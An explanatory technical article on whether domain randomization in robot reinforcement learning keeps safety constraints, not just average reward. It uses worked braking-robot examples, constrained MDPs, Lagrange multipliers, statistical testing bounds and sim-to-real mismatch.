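# Whether domain randomization preserves safety constraints or only average performance

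## Domain randomization and what it means for a constraint to hold

Domain randomization is a method of training a robot's control software in simulation so that it will also work on the physical machine. An engineer simulates many versions of the robot and its surroundings, varying physical parameters such as friction, mass and motor strength, and trains one controller on all of them. Each version, with its parameters fixed, is a *domain*. The controller is a *policy*, a rule that chooses the robot's next action from what it senses. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and engineers mostly train it by reinforcement learning. The robot acts, a *reward* function scores each step by how well the task is going, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

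Learning by trial and error takes many attempts, and some failures would wreck a real robot, so engineers prefer to train in simulation. But a simulator and a real robot respond differently to the same action, a difference called the *sim-to-real gap*. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trace it to several causes. Tuning a simulator to match a particular robot is slow and error-prone. Simulators also omit effects such as flexing parts, play in the gears and wear, and their rendered camera images lack the richness and noise of real ones. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) sent the same target motion to a Fetch robot arm and a simulated copy, and the joint movements differed significantly, more in some joints than in others. They also warn that policies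 trained in simulation tend to exploit the simulator's quirks and learn behaviour that is impossible on the real machine. Training a policy in thousands of different simulators gives it less opportunity to exploit the quirks of any one.

### The training procedure

Some engineering comes before any randomizing. As Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, describe the usual practice, the engineer builds a simulator close to the real set-up and calibrates it, in the hope that the randomized versions will then surround reality. Next the engineer picks a *randomization range* for each uncertain parameter, the interval from which training will draw its value (how to pick it well is a problem of its own). Peng and colleagues, whose arm had to push a puck to a target on a table, randomized 95 parameters. The mass of each arm link ran from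 a quarter of its default to four times the default, joint damping from a fifth to twenty times, and the height of the table from 73 to 77 centimetres. Training then repeats four steps:

1. *Draw the parameters.* At the start of an episode, which is one attempt at the task, the program draws a value for every parameter and holds it until the episode ends. In the puck task an episode lasted about four seconds. Sensor noise and the time between actions were exceptions and varied from step to step.
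2. *Run the policy.* The policy acts in that domain while the program records states, actions and rewards. Nobody tells the policy which values the program drew.
3. *Pool the data.* The episode goes into a common store, together with episodes from all the other domains.
4. *Update one policy.* The learning algorithm takes a batch from the store, 128 episodes in this case, and adjusts the weights of the single policy so as to raise its expected reward.

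Peng and colleagues made about 8,000 such updates, which took some eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. Written as a formula, with $\xi$ for one draw of the parameters, $\mu$ for the distribution behind the draws and $\pi$ for the policy, the procedure looks for

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\Big].$$

The inner expectation is the total reward that the policy can expect in one domain. The outer one averages that figure over domains.

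Memory helps because the policy is never given the parameters. If its input includes its last few pushes and how the puck moved, it can infer whether the puck is heavy and push accordingly. Chen and colleagues prove that the policy with the best average over hidden domains will in general depend on the history of the episode, whereas in a single known domain the current state is enough.

### What the early experiments measured

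Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate simple geometric objects on a table, using simulated images with random and deliberately unrealistic textures, lights and camera positions. The idea was that, with enough variety, the real world would look like "just another variation". The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, and a robot using two of the trained detectors picked up the right object amid clutter in 38 of 40 attempts.

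Peng and colleagues carried the idea over to physics. They were not quite the first (they credit Antonova and colleagues with an earlier transfer, in which a robot pivoted an object held in its gripper), but theirs is the paper that later work on randomized dynamics usually cites. They compared four policies, first in simulators with randomized physics and then on the real arm:

| Policy | Success rate in simulation | Success rate on the real arm | Real trials |
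|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized training, with memory | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Randomized training, last eight states and actions as extra input | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Randomized training, no memory | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| No randomization, no memory | 0.51 | 0 | 10 |

The increase from zero to 0.67 is unlikely to be luck, even with so few trials. The differences among the three randomized policies are less certain. Further tests on the arm showed that success depended a good deal on what the engineers randomized. The success rate of the policy with memory dropped to 0.29 when training used a fixed time between actions, and to 0.25 when training left out simulated sensor noise. The fully randomized policy still succeeded at a rate of 0.91 when the researchers taped a packet of chips under the puck, which changed how it slid.

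Success here meant that the puck lay within seven centimetres of the target at the end of the episode. The reward depended only on the puck's distance from the target, so an arm that scraped the table or strained a joint on the way would have scored as well as one that did not. Neither founding paper counted collisions, excessive forces or joint-limit violations. Both set out to show that transfer was possible at all, and their success rates are evidence about task performance, not safety. On the theoretical side, Chen and colleagues prove bounds on the "sim-to-real gap", which they define as the shortfall in reward of the randomized policy against the best possible policy for the real environment. Lee (2026), in the graduate lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, advises engineers to track constraint violations during training as well as total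 return.

### Counting safety separately

A *constraint cost* tracks violations by adding up unsafe events, such as collisions, in a score separate from reward. The designer chooses what counts as unsafe. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk with randomized friction, pushes and sensor errors. Their safe set for the task required, among other things, that the robot's base stay at least 0.67 metres above the ground and roll no more than 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) to either side.

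The standard way to combine the two scores is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $p$ that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution of starting states, a reward $r$, a cost $c$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, write the problem as

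$$\max_\pi \; J_p(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_p(\pi)\le d,$$

$$J_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad C_p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most $d$, the *cost budget*.

One could instead drop the second score and subtract a penalty from the reward each time an unsafe event occurs. Mestres and colleagues tried this on a squatting task, and it worked about as well as their constrained method when they chose the right penalty weight. But the right weight varied a lot from task to task, and they saw no clear way to find it in advance. A budget is easier to state because it is in the same units as the quantity one wants to limit.

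The expectation in $C_p(\pi)$ is an average over runs, which differ even on one robot with fixed physics because starting positions, sensor noise and the policy's own random choices differ. The CMDP constrains this average, so Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe constraints of this type as concerned with "averaged" safety. Domain randomization adds a second average, over domains.

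### Four meanings of "the constraint holds"

With many simulated domains and one real robot, saying that a policy satisfies its constraint can mean at least four things. Let $C_\xi(\pi)$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$ in the domain with parameters $\xi$, and $C_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ its expected cost on the physical robot.

- **Averaged constraint.** The cost, averaged over all training domains, is within budget: $\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}[C_\xi(\pi)]\le d$.
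- **Real-robot constraint.** The expected cost on the one machine that the engineer will deploy is within budget: $C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\le d$.
- **Worst-case constraint.** The expected cost is within budget in every domain of a stated set: $C_\xi(\pi)\le d$ for all $\xi$ in the set.
- **Per-run constraint.** No single run contains an unsafe event. A softer version allows an unsafe event in at most a small share $\delta$ of runs.

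Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels to a shelf and has to brake before touching it. Ignoring discounting, a run has a cost of 1 if the robot bumps the shelf and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.1, or one bump in ten runs. The engineer trains the robot on ten equally likely domains that differ in how slippery the floor is. The resulting policy drives fast. It bumps the shelf in 2% of runs on nine of the floors and in 60% of runs on the slickest floor.

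The average cost over the ten domains is 0.078, so the averaged constraint holds. The worst-case constraint fails, because the cost on the slickest floor is six times the budget. Whether the real-robot constraint holds depends on the floor of the actual warehouse, which was not known during training. The constraint holds on an ordinary floor, where the expected cost is 0.02, but the cost may be 0.6 if the floor is freshly polished.

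Suppose the engineer then trains a slower policy that bumps the shelf in 1% of runs on the nine ordinary floors and in 8% on the slickest. This policy meets the worst-case constraint. It also meets the real-robot constraint, as long as the warehouse floor behaves like one of the ten. If there is oil on the floor and the robot slides further than in any training domain, we can't tell from the ten bump rates whether the policy meets the real-robot constraint. The policy still fails the strict per-run constraint. On the slickest floor, the chance of at least one bump in ten runs is about 57%.

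A policy that meets the worst-case constraint on all training domains also meets the averaged one, because an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. The converse is false, as the fast policy shows. No condition on the simulators implies anything about the real robot without an assumption about how closely some simulator resembles it.

Going from expected cost to single runs requires more care. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability that a run contains any unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe states in the run. If a policy spends on average 0.05 time steps per run in unsafe states, then at most 5% of its runs can contain one. But once the budget allows an expected count of 1 or more, the inequality no longer limits the probability. The expected count can also be much larger than the probability. A policy that has contact in only 1% of its runs,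 but for 50 steps each time, has an expected count of 0.5. Mestres and colleagues state that expected-cost constraints and probabilistic ones "are not equivalent", and they work out how discounting affects the link between them. By their formula, in a run of 500 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, an expected-cost constraint designed to keep the share of unsafe runs below $\delta$ guarantees only that it stays below about $30\,\delta$. For a target of 5%, that bound is about 150%, so the constraint guarantees nothing about the share of unsafe runs.

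Mestres and colleagues report that constraining the share of unsafe runs directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse, with only one yes or no per run. They instead trained on a cumulative cost and plotted it alongside the share of episodes with at least one violation. Stricter formulations also tend to reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues note.

The phrase *violation rate* has the same ambiguity, because it can refer to domains or to trials. The fast parcel robot exceeds its budget in one domain out of ten, so its violation rate over domains is 10%. It bumps the shelf in 7.8% of all simulated runs, so its violation rate over trials is 7.8%, but on the polished floor alone that rate is 60%. A reader cannot tell from any of these figures how safe the robot is without knowing what it was measured over.

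The obvious way to add a constraint to domain randomization is to average the cost in the same way as the reward. In their paper, As and colleagues write the constraint this way and then point out that it does not guarantee safety in the real environment. A person standing next to the robot cares whether the constraint holds on the real robot, and for some hazards whether it holds on every run. How far training on the average also achieves these stricter kinds of safety is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

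## What an averaged constraint promises

Suppose the real robot behaves exactly like one of the training domains, but nobody knows which. Few real robots match any simulator this well, but the assumption rules out modelling error. If the policy met its constraint in training and the real robot still exceeds the budget, the averaging is the cause.

With a cost budget added, domain randomization becomes a randomized CMDP, which As and colleagues write as

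$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]\le d.$$

Here $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected reward in the domain with parameters $\xi$, just as $C_\xi(\pi)$ is the expected cost. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) describes averaging reward over simulators as risk-neutral toward model uncertainty. The constraint above is risk-neutral about safety in the same way, so a domain with a very high cost counts only in proportion to how often it is drawn.

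If a company deploys a thousand robots, and friction, mass and other parameters vary across the fleet as they did in training, the averaged constraint keeps the average cost per robot within budget. For a single robot, it limits the cost the engineer should expect before she knows which domain the robot is in. As and colleagues interpret $\mu$ this way, as a prior over the unknown parameters of the real system. But a deployed robot's parameters have particular values, so its cost is $C_\xi(\pi)$ for one $\xi$.

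### One multiplier for every domain

A common way to train under a budget is to put a price on cost. The price is a number $\lambda\ge 0$, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and the algorithm works with the combined score

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_\xi(\pi)-\lambda\,C_\xi(\pi)\big]+\lambda d.$$

Training alternates between two steps. One improves the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The other adjusts the price by a small step size $\alpha$:

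$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}[C_\xi(\pi)]-d)\big).$$

The Lagrange multiplier rises when the average cost is above the budget $d$ and falls when it is below. The update depends on the costs only through their average, so if nine domains are well below budget and a tenth is far above it, but the average equals $d$, the multiplier does not change.

If a policy can work out from its recent history which domain it is in, its behaviour in one domain does not restrict its behaviour in another. For a given $\lambda$, the problem then separates into one problem per domain, each of which is to maximize $J_\xi-\lambda C_\xi$. Operations researchers use the same decomposition for nearly independent tasks that share a limited resource, which corresponds to the cost budget in domain randomization. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*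 (2021) splits such problems into independent parts, and *Weakly Coupled Deep Q-Networks* (2023) scores each part by its reward minus the same $\lambda$ times the resource it uses.

Because the same multiplier $\lambda$ applies in every domain, the best policy incurs extra cost wherever each unit adds more than $\lambda$ of reward. It therefore accumulates cost in the domains where unsafe behaviour yields the most reward.

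In an invented example, there are ten equally likely domains and the budget for average cost is 25. The most reward a policy can earn at cost $c$ is $\sqrt{c}$ in nine of the domains and $4\sqrt{c}$ in the tenth. At the optimum, one more unit of cost adds the same reward, $\lambda$, in every domain. That happens at a cost of 10 in each of the nine domains and 160 in the tenth, with $\lambda\approx 0.16$. The average cost is then 25 and the average reward is 7.9. Holding every domain to a cost of 25 would give an average reward of only 6.5. An algorithm that solves the averaged problem correctly will therefore concentrate the danger in the tenth domain, because doing so earns 22% more reward.

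The same difficulty arises with starting states. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) object that a limit on expected cost over all starting states lets any particular state be unsafe and gives no way of telling which ones are. Their argument carries over to domains because the program draws $\xi$ at the start of an episode and holds it fixed, so one can treat $\xi$ as a hidden part of the starting state. As with domains, keeping to the budget from every starting state is a stricter requirement than keeping to it on average. In their test, a car with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² approaches an obstacle, and simple physics determines the distances and speeds from which it can still stop. The method with the averaged constraint recovered the boundary of this set poorly.

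When one multiplier covers all states, the policy is usually too cautious where there is little danger and still unsafe where there is a lot, according to Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. Ma and colleagues gave each state its own multiplier and report fewer violations and higher reward. If every starting state has a safe policy, the stricter constraint itself can't explain the higher reward, because tightening a constraint never raises the best attainable reward. The increase presumably came from better training.

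Zhang and colleagues point out that the multiplier reacts only after the policy has changed, so the policy can swing between violating the budget and being needlessly careful during training. An engineer who stops training at the wrong point may end up with a policy that violates even the averaged constraint.

### Two ways to average 25

Ten domains meet an average cost limit of 25 if nine have a cost of 10 and the tenth has a cost of 160, but also if nine have a cost of 27 and the tenth has a cost of 7.

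| | Cost in nine domains | Cost in the tenth | Average cost | Share of domains over budget | Highest cost as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One severe violation | 10 | 160 | 25 | 10% | 6.4 |
| Nine mild violations | 27 | 7 | 25 | 90% | 1.08 |

Both policies satisfy the averaged constraint exactly, and a training curve of average cost would look the same for both. Which is worse depends on what the cost counts. If each unit is a moment when a motor runs slightly hot, 27 instead of 25 hardly matters, whereas 160 might burn the motor out. If the budget marks the point at which a part fails, the second policy ruins nine robots in ten and the first ruins one in ten. The first policy therefore looks better if only the violation rate over domains is reported, and the second looks better if only the highest cost is.

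The average does limit how bad things can get, through *Markov's inequality*. Costs are never negative, so if they average at most $d$, the share of domains with a cost of at least $k$ times $d$ is at most $1/k$:

$$\Pr_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\ge k\,d\big]\le \frac{1}{k}.$$

With a budget of 25, at most half of the domains can have a cost of 50 or more, and at most a tenth can have a cost of 250 or more. At the budget itself, $k$ is 1, so the inequality allows a share of 100%. The domains can't all exceed the budget, because then their average would too, but nine out of ten can, as the second policy shows, and so can 999 out of 1,000.

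By the same inequality, training with an averaged budget of 1.25 is enough to ensure that at most 5% of domains reach a cost of 25. That budget is a twentieth of the acceptable cost, and for many tasks it would leave a robot that hardly moves. It is so small because the inequality must hold for the worst possible spread of costs, and most actual spreads would need far less caution.

Rare domains cause a further problem because the program estimates the average cost from a sample. Suppose 1% of domains have a cost of 2,000 each and the rest have a cost of 5. The true average is 24.95, just within budget. A random batch of 100 domains contains no high-cost ones about 37% of the time, and the estimated average is then 5. The update then lowers the penalty on cost, although the policy's true average is already almost at the limit.

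### Stopping within two metres

In the example with square roots, the policy could recognize its domain. A braking robot shows what happens when it can't. The robot drives towards a shelf and has to stop within 2 metres of the point where it starts to brake. On a level floor with friction coefficient $f$, it can slow down by at most $9.81f$ metres per second every second, so the highest speed from which it can stop in time is

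$$v_{\max}(f)=\sqrt{2\times f\times 9.81\times 2}.$$

Training draws the friction coefficient $f$ uniformly between 0.3 and 0.9. The safe top speed is 3.43 m/s on the most slippery floor and 5.94 m/s on the least slippery. The reward is speed. Each overshoot counts as 1 toward the constraint, which limits the average to 0.1. The robot cannot sense friction before it brakes, so its policy is a single speed for all floors.

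An averaged budget of 0.1 allows overshoot in 10% of domains. The slickest tenth of the range has friction from 0.30 to 0.36, so the best policy drives at $v_{\max}(0.36)$, which is 3.76 m/s. It stops in time on every floor with friction above 0.36 but overshoots every time on floors below that. At a friction of 0.30, it needs 2.4 metres to stop.

The average of 10% therefore means that the robot overshoots in every run on the slickest tenth of floors and never on the rest. A policy that overshot in one run out of ten on every floor would have the same average. Under that policy, a warehouse owner would see about ten overshoots in a hundred runs whatever her floor, whereas under the first she would see either none or a hundred. Accepting failure on the slickest tenth of floors lets the robot go about a third of a metre per second, or 9.5%, faster than the speed that is safe on all floors.

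Memory might seem to solve this, because the robot could tap its brakes early on, estimate the friction from how much it slows down, and then drive at $v_{\max}(f)$ on any floor. It would be faster than the single-speed policy on nearly every floor and would never overshoot.

But this careful policy leaves the budget unused, and the averaged problem has a better solution. Suppose the motors allow at most 6 m/s. Ignoring the stopping limit on a floor with friction $f$ gains $6-v_{\max}(f)$ in speed, and that gain is largest on the slickest floors. The optimal policy therefore respects the limit on nine floors out of ten and drives at 6 m/s on the rest, where friction is below 0.36 and the robot needs between 5.1 and 6.1 metres to stop. The multiplier settles at 2.24 m/s per overshoot, which is the gain at a friction of exactly 0.36. The average cost is still 0.1. Memory lets the robot identify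 the dangerous floors, and the averaged objective makes it drive fastest on them.

A real designer would probably notice this and change the cost, for instance by making it grow with the distance of the overshoot. That would raise the cost of driving at full speed on slick floors, but the policy could still use its budget on whichever floors then offer the most speed per unit of cost.

### Whether the guarantees for reward extend to cost

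Chen and colleagues also assume that the real environment is one of the training domains, and they prove that domain randomization can then work well. Their bounds on lost reward concern the ideal randomized policy, the one with the highest average reward over equally likely domains. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode. A bad policy can lose an amount proportional to $H$. The ideal randomized policy loses much less under these conditions:

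- With a finite number $M$ of domains, any two of which respond measurably differently to at least one action in some state, the loss grows roughly with the cube of $\log H$.
- With $M$ domains that may be almost alike, it grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$.
- With continuous ranges it also grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$, provided that domains close to the real one make up a positive share of the draws and that the policy's reward varies smoothly among them.

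In all three cases the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. The policy needs memory for this, since without it the total loss can grow in proportion to $H$. The results also require that the robot can get from any state to any other within a limited expected number of steps.

The proof starts with a reference policy. In the simplest case, this policy spends the first part of the episode on actions whose outcomes differ between domains, rules out the domains that don't fit, and then acts optimally in the one that remains. Suppose it loses at most $C$ in every domain. The ideal randomized policy has the best average, so its average loss is also at most $C$. No policy can beat the best one for a given domain, so losses are never negative, and gains in some domains can't offset a large loss in another. The loss in any one of the $M$ domains is therefore at most $M\times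 C$.

The last step also works for costs because they are never negative. Again by Markov's inequality, if the average cost over $M$ equally likely domains is at most $d$, the cost in any one of them is at most $M\times d$. With ten domains and a budget of 25, the real robot's cost is at most 250 if it matches one of the domains. For continuous ranges, the same reasoning gives a limit of $d/q+e$, where $q$ is the share of draws that land close to the real robot and $e$ is the largest difference in cost among those close domains. If 10% of draws are close, the real robot's cost could be as high as ten times the budget plus $e$.

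The factor of $M$ matters little for reward, because $C$ grows more slowly than $H$, so the loss is small relative to the length of a long enough episode. But a safety budget doesn't grow with episode length, so exceeding it tenfold is a violation however long the robot runs.

If applied to the combined score, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, the theorems would also limit how much of that score the policy loses on the real robot. But a policy with an excellent combined score can still have a very high cost if its reward is large enough to offset it, as happened in the domain with a cost of 160. If training rewards a policy only for avoiding cost, the theorems can be applied to cost alone, and they then limit how far the cost on the real robot can exceed the lowest attainable cost. That limit still grows with the length of the episode, and such a policy may stand still.

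Memory only partly helps a policy satisfy safety constraints. A policy that has identified its domain can avoid that domain's hazards if its training gives it a reason to. But the reference policy performs poorly at the start of an episode, while it is still identifying the domain. A long episode makes up for the lost performance, but not for an accident during that period, such as a robot arm breaking a glass while learning how much force the glass can take.

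Breaking a glass also violates the requirement that every state be reachable from every other. Chen and colleagues use a small example to show why they need this requirement. At the start, the policy chooses among $M$ actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward forever, and the others lead to states that never give any. The domains differ only in which action is the right one, and the policy can't observe anything beforehand that identifies it. The best it can do is guess, and with ten domains it guesses wrong 90% of the time. If the wrong actions led to a fall from which the robot couldn't get up, memory wouldn't help.

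Another of their examples shows that a policy can do poorly in a rare domain even when nothing irreversible happens. The policy chooses between two actions at each step. The first gives a reward of 0.5 in every domain. The second gives a reward of 1 in one domain and less than 0.25 in all the others. With episodes of 100 steps, the construction has 405 domains. Trying the second action even once loses more than 0.25 in 404 of them. In the remaining domain, switching to it for the whole episode gains 50, but the chance of being there is one in 405, so the expected gain is about 0.12. The policy with the best average therefore never tries the second action. Although it has memory, it never finds out whether it is in the exceptional domain, and there it gets half the reward it could.

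A method can optimize average performance and still require safety in every domain. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) studies controllers for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action. It looks for the controller with the lowest average cost, where cost measures performance, among those that stabilize every system in the training distribution. This assumes that such a controller exists, which is true if the systems are similar enough. The randomized CMDP above has no comparable requirement for each individual domain.

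### Testing a finished policy on sampled domains

An engineer who has trained on an average can still find out how often the finished policy breaks its constraint. She draws $N$ new domains from the training distribution and checks the policy in each. If the true violation rate over domains is $\varepsilon$ or more, the chance that all $N$ pass is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Requiring this chance to be at most $\beta$ gives

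$$N\ge\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\!\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

For $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\beta=5\%$, the formula gives 299. If 299 domains show no violation, she can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is under 1%.

| To show a violation rate under | Clean domains needed, 95% confidence | Clean domains needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

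Control engineers have relied on this kind of calculation for decades, partly because exact worst-case analysis is often computationally intractable. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) credits Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, and separately Khargonekar and Tikku, with the sample-size bounds. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* (2007) gives the formula for the number of draws that will expose a system that fails on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its possible parameter values. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) uses the formula to test whether a given controller stabilizes a randomly drawn system. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters, so 299 draws are enough whether training randomizes friction alone or 95 quantities, as Peng and colleagues did.

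The engineer has to fix the policy before she draws the test domains. If she tests 20 candidate policies, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and keeps any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The conclusion also no longer follows if there is a single violation among the 299 domains. To reach it with one violation, she would have needed to plan for 473 domains.

She also has to decide what counts as a pass. The braking robot either overshoots on a given floor or doesn't, so one run per floor is enough. In most tasks, runs in the same domain differ, and she needs many of them to tell whether that domain's expected cost is within budget. If she does only one run in each of 299 domains and sees no accident, she has bounded the accident rate averaged over domains. A policy that always fails in 0.9% of domains and never in the rest would also meet that bound.

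The result holds only for the training distribution. A braking robot that drives at 3.46 m/s overshoots on all floors with friction below 0.305. These floors make up 0.8% of the training range of 0.3 to 0.9, so the robot's violation rate is under 1%. If its customers all have polished floors with friction spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.35, the same policy overshoots every time on 10% of those floors.

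## When no training simulator matches the robot

A policy can stay within its budget in every training domain and still exceed it on the real robot if none of those domains matches the robot. Suppose the braking robot drives at 3.43 m/s, slow enough to stop within 2 metres on the slickest training floor, where friction is 0.3. It never overshoots in training, so it meets both the average and the worst-case constraints. If someone then spills oil in the warehouse and friction falls to 0.2, the robot needs 3 metres to stop and overshoots in every run.

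The guarantees of Chen and colleagues don't apply here because they require the real environment to be in the training set. The problem is *coverage*, meaning whether the training domains can produce the real robot's behaviour.

### Three kinds of mismatch

On the oily floor, friction was below its randomization range. The engineer knew that friction was uncertain but misjudged how low it could go. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that properties such as friction, mass and inertia can be hard to measure precisely and may change over time. A range that covers a new robot may therefore not cover the same robot after a year's use.

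An engineer can also leave a parameter out of the randomization. Suppose she leaves the simulator's brake delay at zero, but the real brakes take a tenth of a second to respond. At 3.43 m/s, the robot travels another 34 centimetres before it starts to slow down. It then overshoots on every floor with friction below 0.36, including floors well inside the training range. Testing the policy on 299 fresh domains would not reveal the problem, because the delay is zero in all of them. Some of the simulated tests by As and colleagues include this kind of mismatch. In one navigation task, training keeps the robot's mass and joint damping fixed, while the test lowers damping by up to 40% and raises mass by up to 5%.

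The simulator may also lack the relevant physics, leaving no parameter to randomize. A *bicycle model* of a car merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. In its simplest form, the car always travels where its wheels point, so only the steering angle and the distance between the axles determine how tightly it turns. A real car needs sideways force from its tyres to turn, and grip limits that force. With a friction coefficient of 0.9, it can follow a bend with a radius of one metre at up to about 3 m/s. At 4 m/s it slides outwards, perhaps into an obstacle that the simulated car would have missed. Changing the axle distance in the model scales the turning radius by the same factor at every speed, so no value fits both a slow car that follows its wheels and a fast one that slides. As and colleagues train a simulated race car on a bicycle model without tyre forces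 and test it on one that includes them.

Simulators also often treat motors as perfect sources of torque, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a paper on robot hands, notes that because of such omissions, the same command produces different forces on the real robot than in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues also point to the battery, whose voltage drops under load. A real joint may therefore briefly lack the torque for a fast movement that the simulated joint performs easily.

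Widening a range can sometimes imitate an effect that the simulator lacks. If the simulator had no setting for brake delay, the engineer could lower the simulated friction from 0.3 to 0.256. At 3.43 m/s, the simulated robot would then stop in 2.34 metres, like the real one on a floor with friction 0.3. But at lower speeds the simulation would underestimate the stopping distance. At 2 m/s, the simulated robot would stop in 0.80 metres and the real one in 0.88.

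For their simulated car, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter, which governs how fast the car can drive, in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policies still violated the constraint in the test simulator. This is one parameter in one task, and another choice might have worked better. Missing physics also doesn't always cause a failure. Peng and colleagues' robot arm still pushed its puck to the target with a packet of chips taped underneath the puck.

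### How far real cost can exceed simulated cost

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference in a given policy's reward between the two. A large reality gap need not produce a large difference in reward or cost, because the policy may not depend on what the simulator models inaccurately. As and colleagues prove a bound that relates the error in a policy's cost to the error in the simulators' transitions.

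Let $p_\xi$ be the transition rule of a simulated domain and $p_{\text{real}}$ that of the robot. Let $V(s)$ be the discounted cost that the policy can expect on the real robot from state $s$ onwards. Now imagine a run in which the simulator produces the first $k$ transitions and the real robot produces the rest. With $k=0$ this is a real run, and as $k$ grows it approaches a simulated one. Raising $k$ by one replaces a single real transition with a simulated one. The expected cost changes only because the robot may land in a different next state, from which its future cost is different. Adding up these changes gives

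$$C_\xi(\pi)-C_{\text{real}}(\pi)=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k+1}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_\xi}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p_{\text{real}}}[V(s')]\Big],$$

where the outer expectation is over the state and action at step $k$ of a simulated run.

The next step is to limit the difference inside the brackets. Suppose $V$ changes by at most $L_C$ for each unit of distance between two states. If the simulator puts the robot 3 centimetres from where it would really end up, the future cost differs by at most $0.03\,L_C$, with distance in metres. When the next state is random, the *Wasserstein distance* $D_W$ takes the place of the 3 centimetres. It is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The difference inside the brackets is therefore at most $L_C\,D_W$. Averaging over domains gives the bound, which As and colleagues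 describe as an application of the "simulation lemma":

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\bar C(\pi)+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L_C\,\bar D(\pi).$$

The first term on the right, $\bar C(\pi)$, is the simulated cost averaged over domains, which training constrains. The second is an allowance for model error, in which $\bar D(\pi)$ is the Wasserstein distance averaged over domains and over the transitions of simulated runs. The allowance depends on four things:

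- **The discount factor.** The fraction $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ adds up the discounted weights of all the transitions in a run. It is 9 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 99 for $\gamma=0.99$, so errors matter more when the designer counts cost further into the future.
- **The Lipschitz constant $L_C$.** This is the largest rate at which future cost can change with the state. It is small on an open floor, where a few centimetres hardly matter, and large beside a staircase.
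- **The Wasserstein distance.** It measures how wrong a simulator is about the next state, for each state and action separately.
- **The policy's visits.** In the average $\bar D(\pi)$, each state and action counts in proportion to its share of the discounted time in a simulated run, with a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ on step $t$. A simulator may be badly wrong about stairs, but this adds nothing if the simulated policy never goes near them.

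The bound quickly becomes loose. Suppose cost is at most 1 per step, $\gamma=0.9$ and $L_C=10$. If every transition is off by 0.1, the bound allows real and simulated cost to differ by $9\times 10\times 0.1=9$. The discounted cost of a run can never exceed 10, so the upper limit is uninformative for any policy with an average simulated cost above 1. The proof limits the absolute difference between real and simulated cost, so a robot whose simulators are badly wrong may also turn out safer than in simulation.

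Nobody can calculate the allowance before deployment, since it depends on the real robot's transitions. The bound motivates SPiDR, a training method by As and colleagues that estimates the allowance from disagreement among the randomized simulators.

### What the bound assumes

The real robot doesn't have to match any of the training domains, but the bound depends on other assumptions:

- **Only the transitions differ.** The simulators and the robot share the same states, actions, cost function and distribution of starting states. This is harder to satisfy than it sounds. A battery's voltage depends on temperature, age and recent load, so if the simulator's state leaves the battery out, that state doesn't determine how the real robot is likely to move next. One would have to add the battery's condition to the state. The bound also has no term for sensor errors, although *Closing the Reality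 Gap* lists noisy real-world perception among its main causes of failed transfer.
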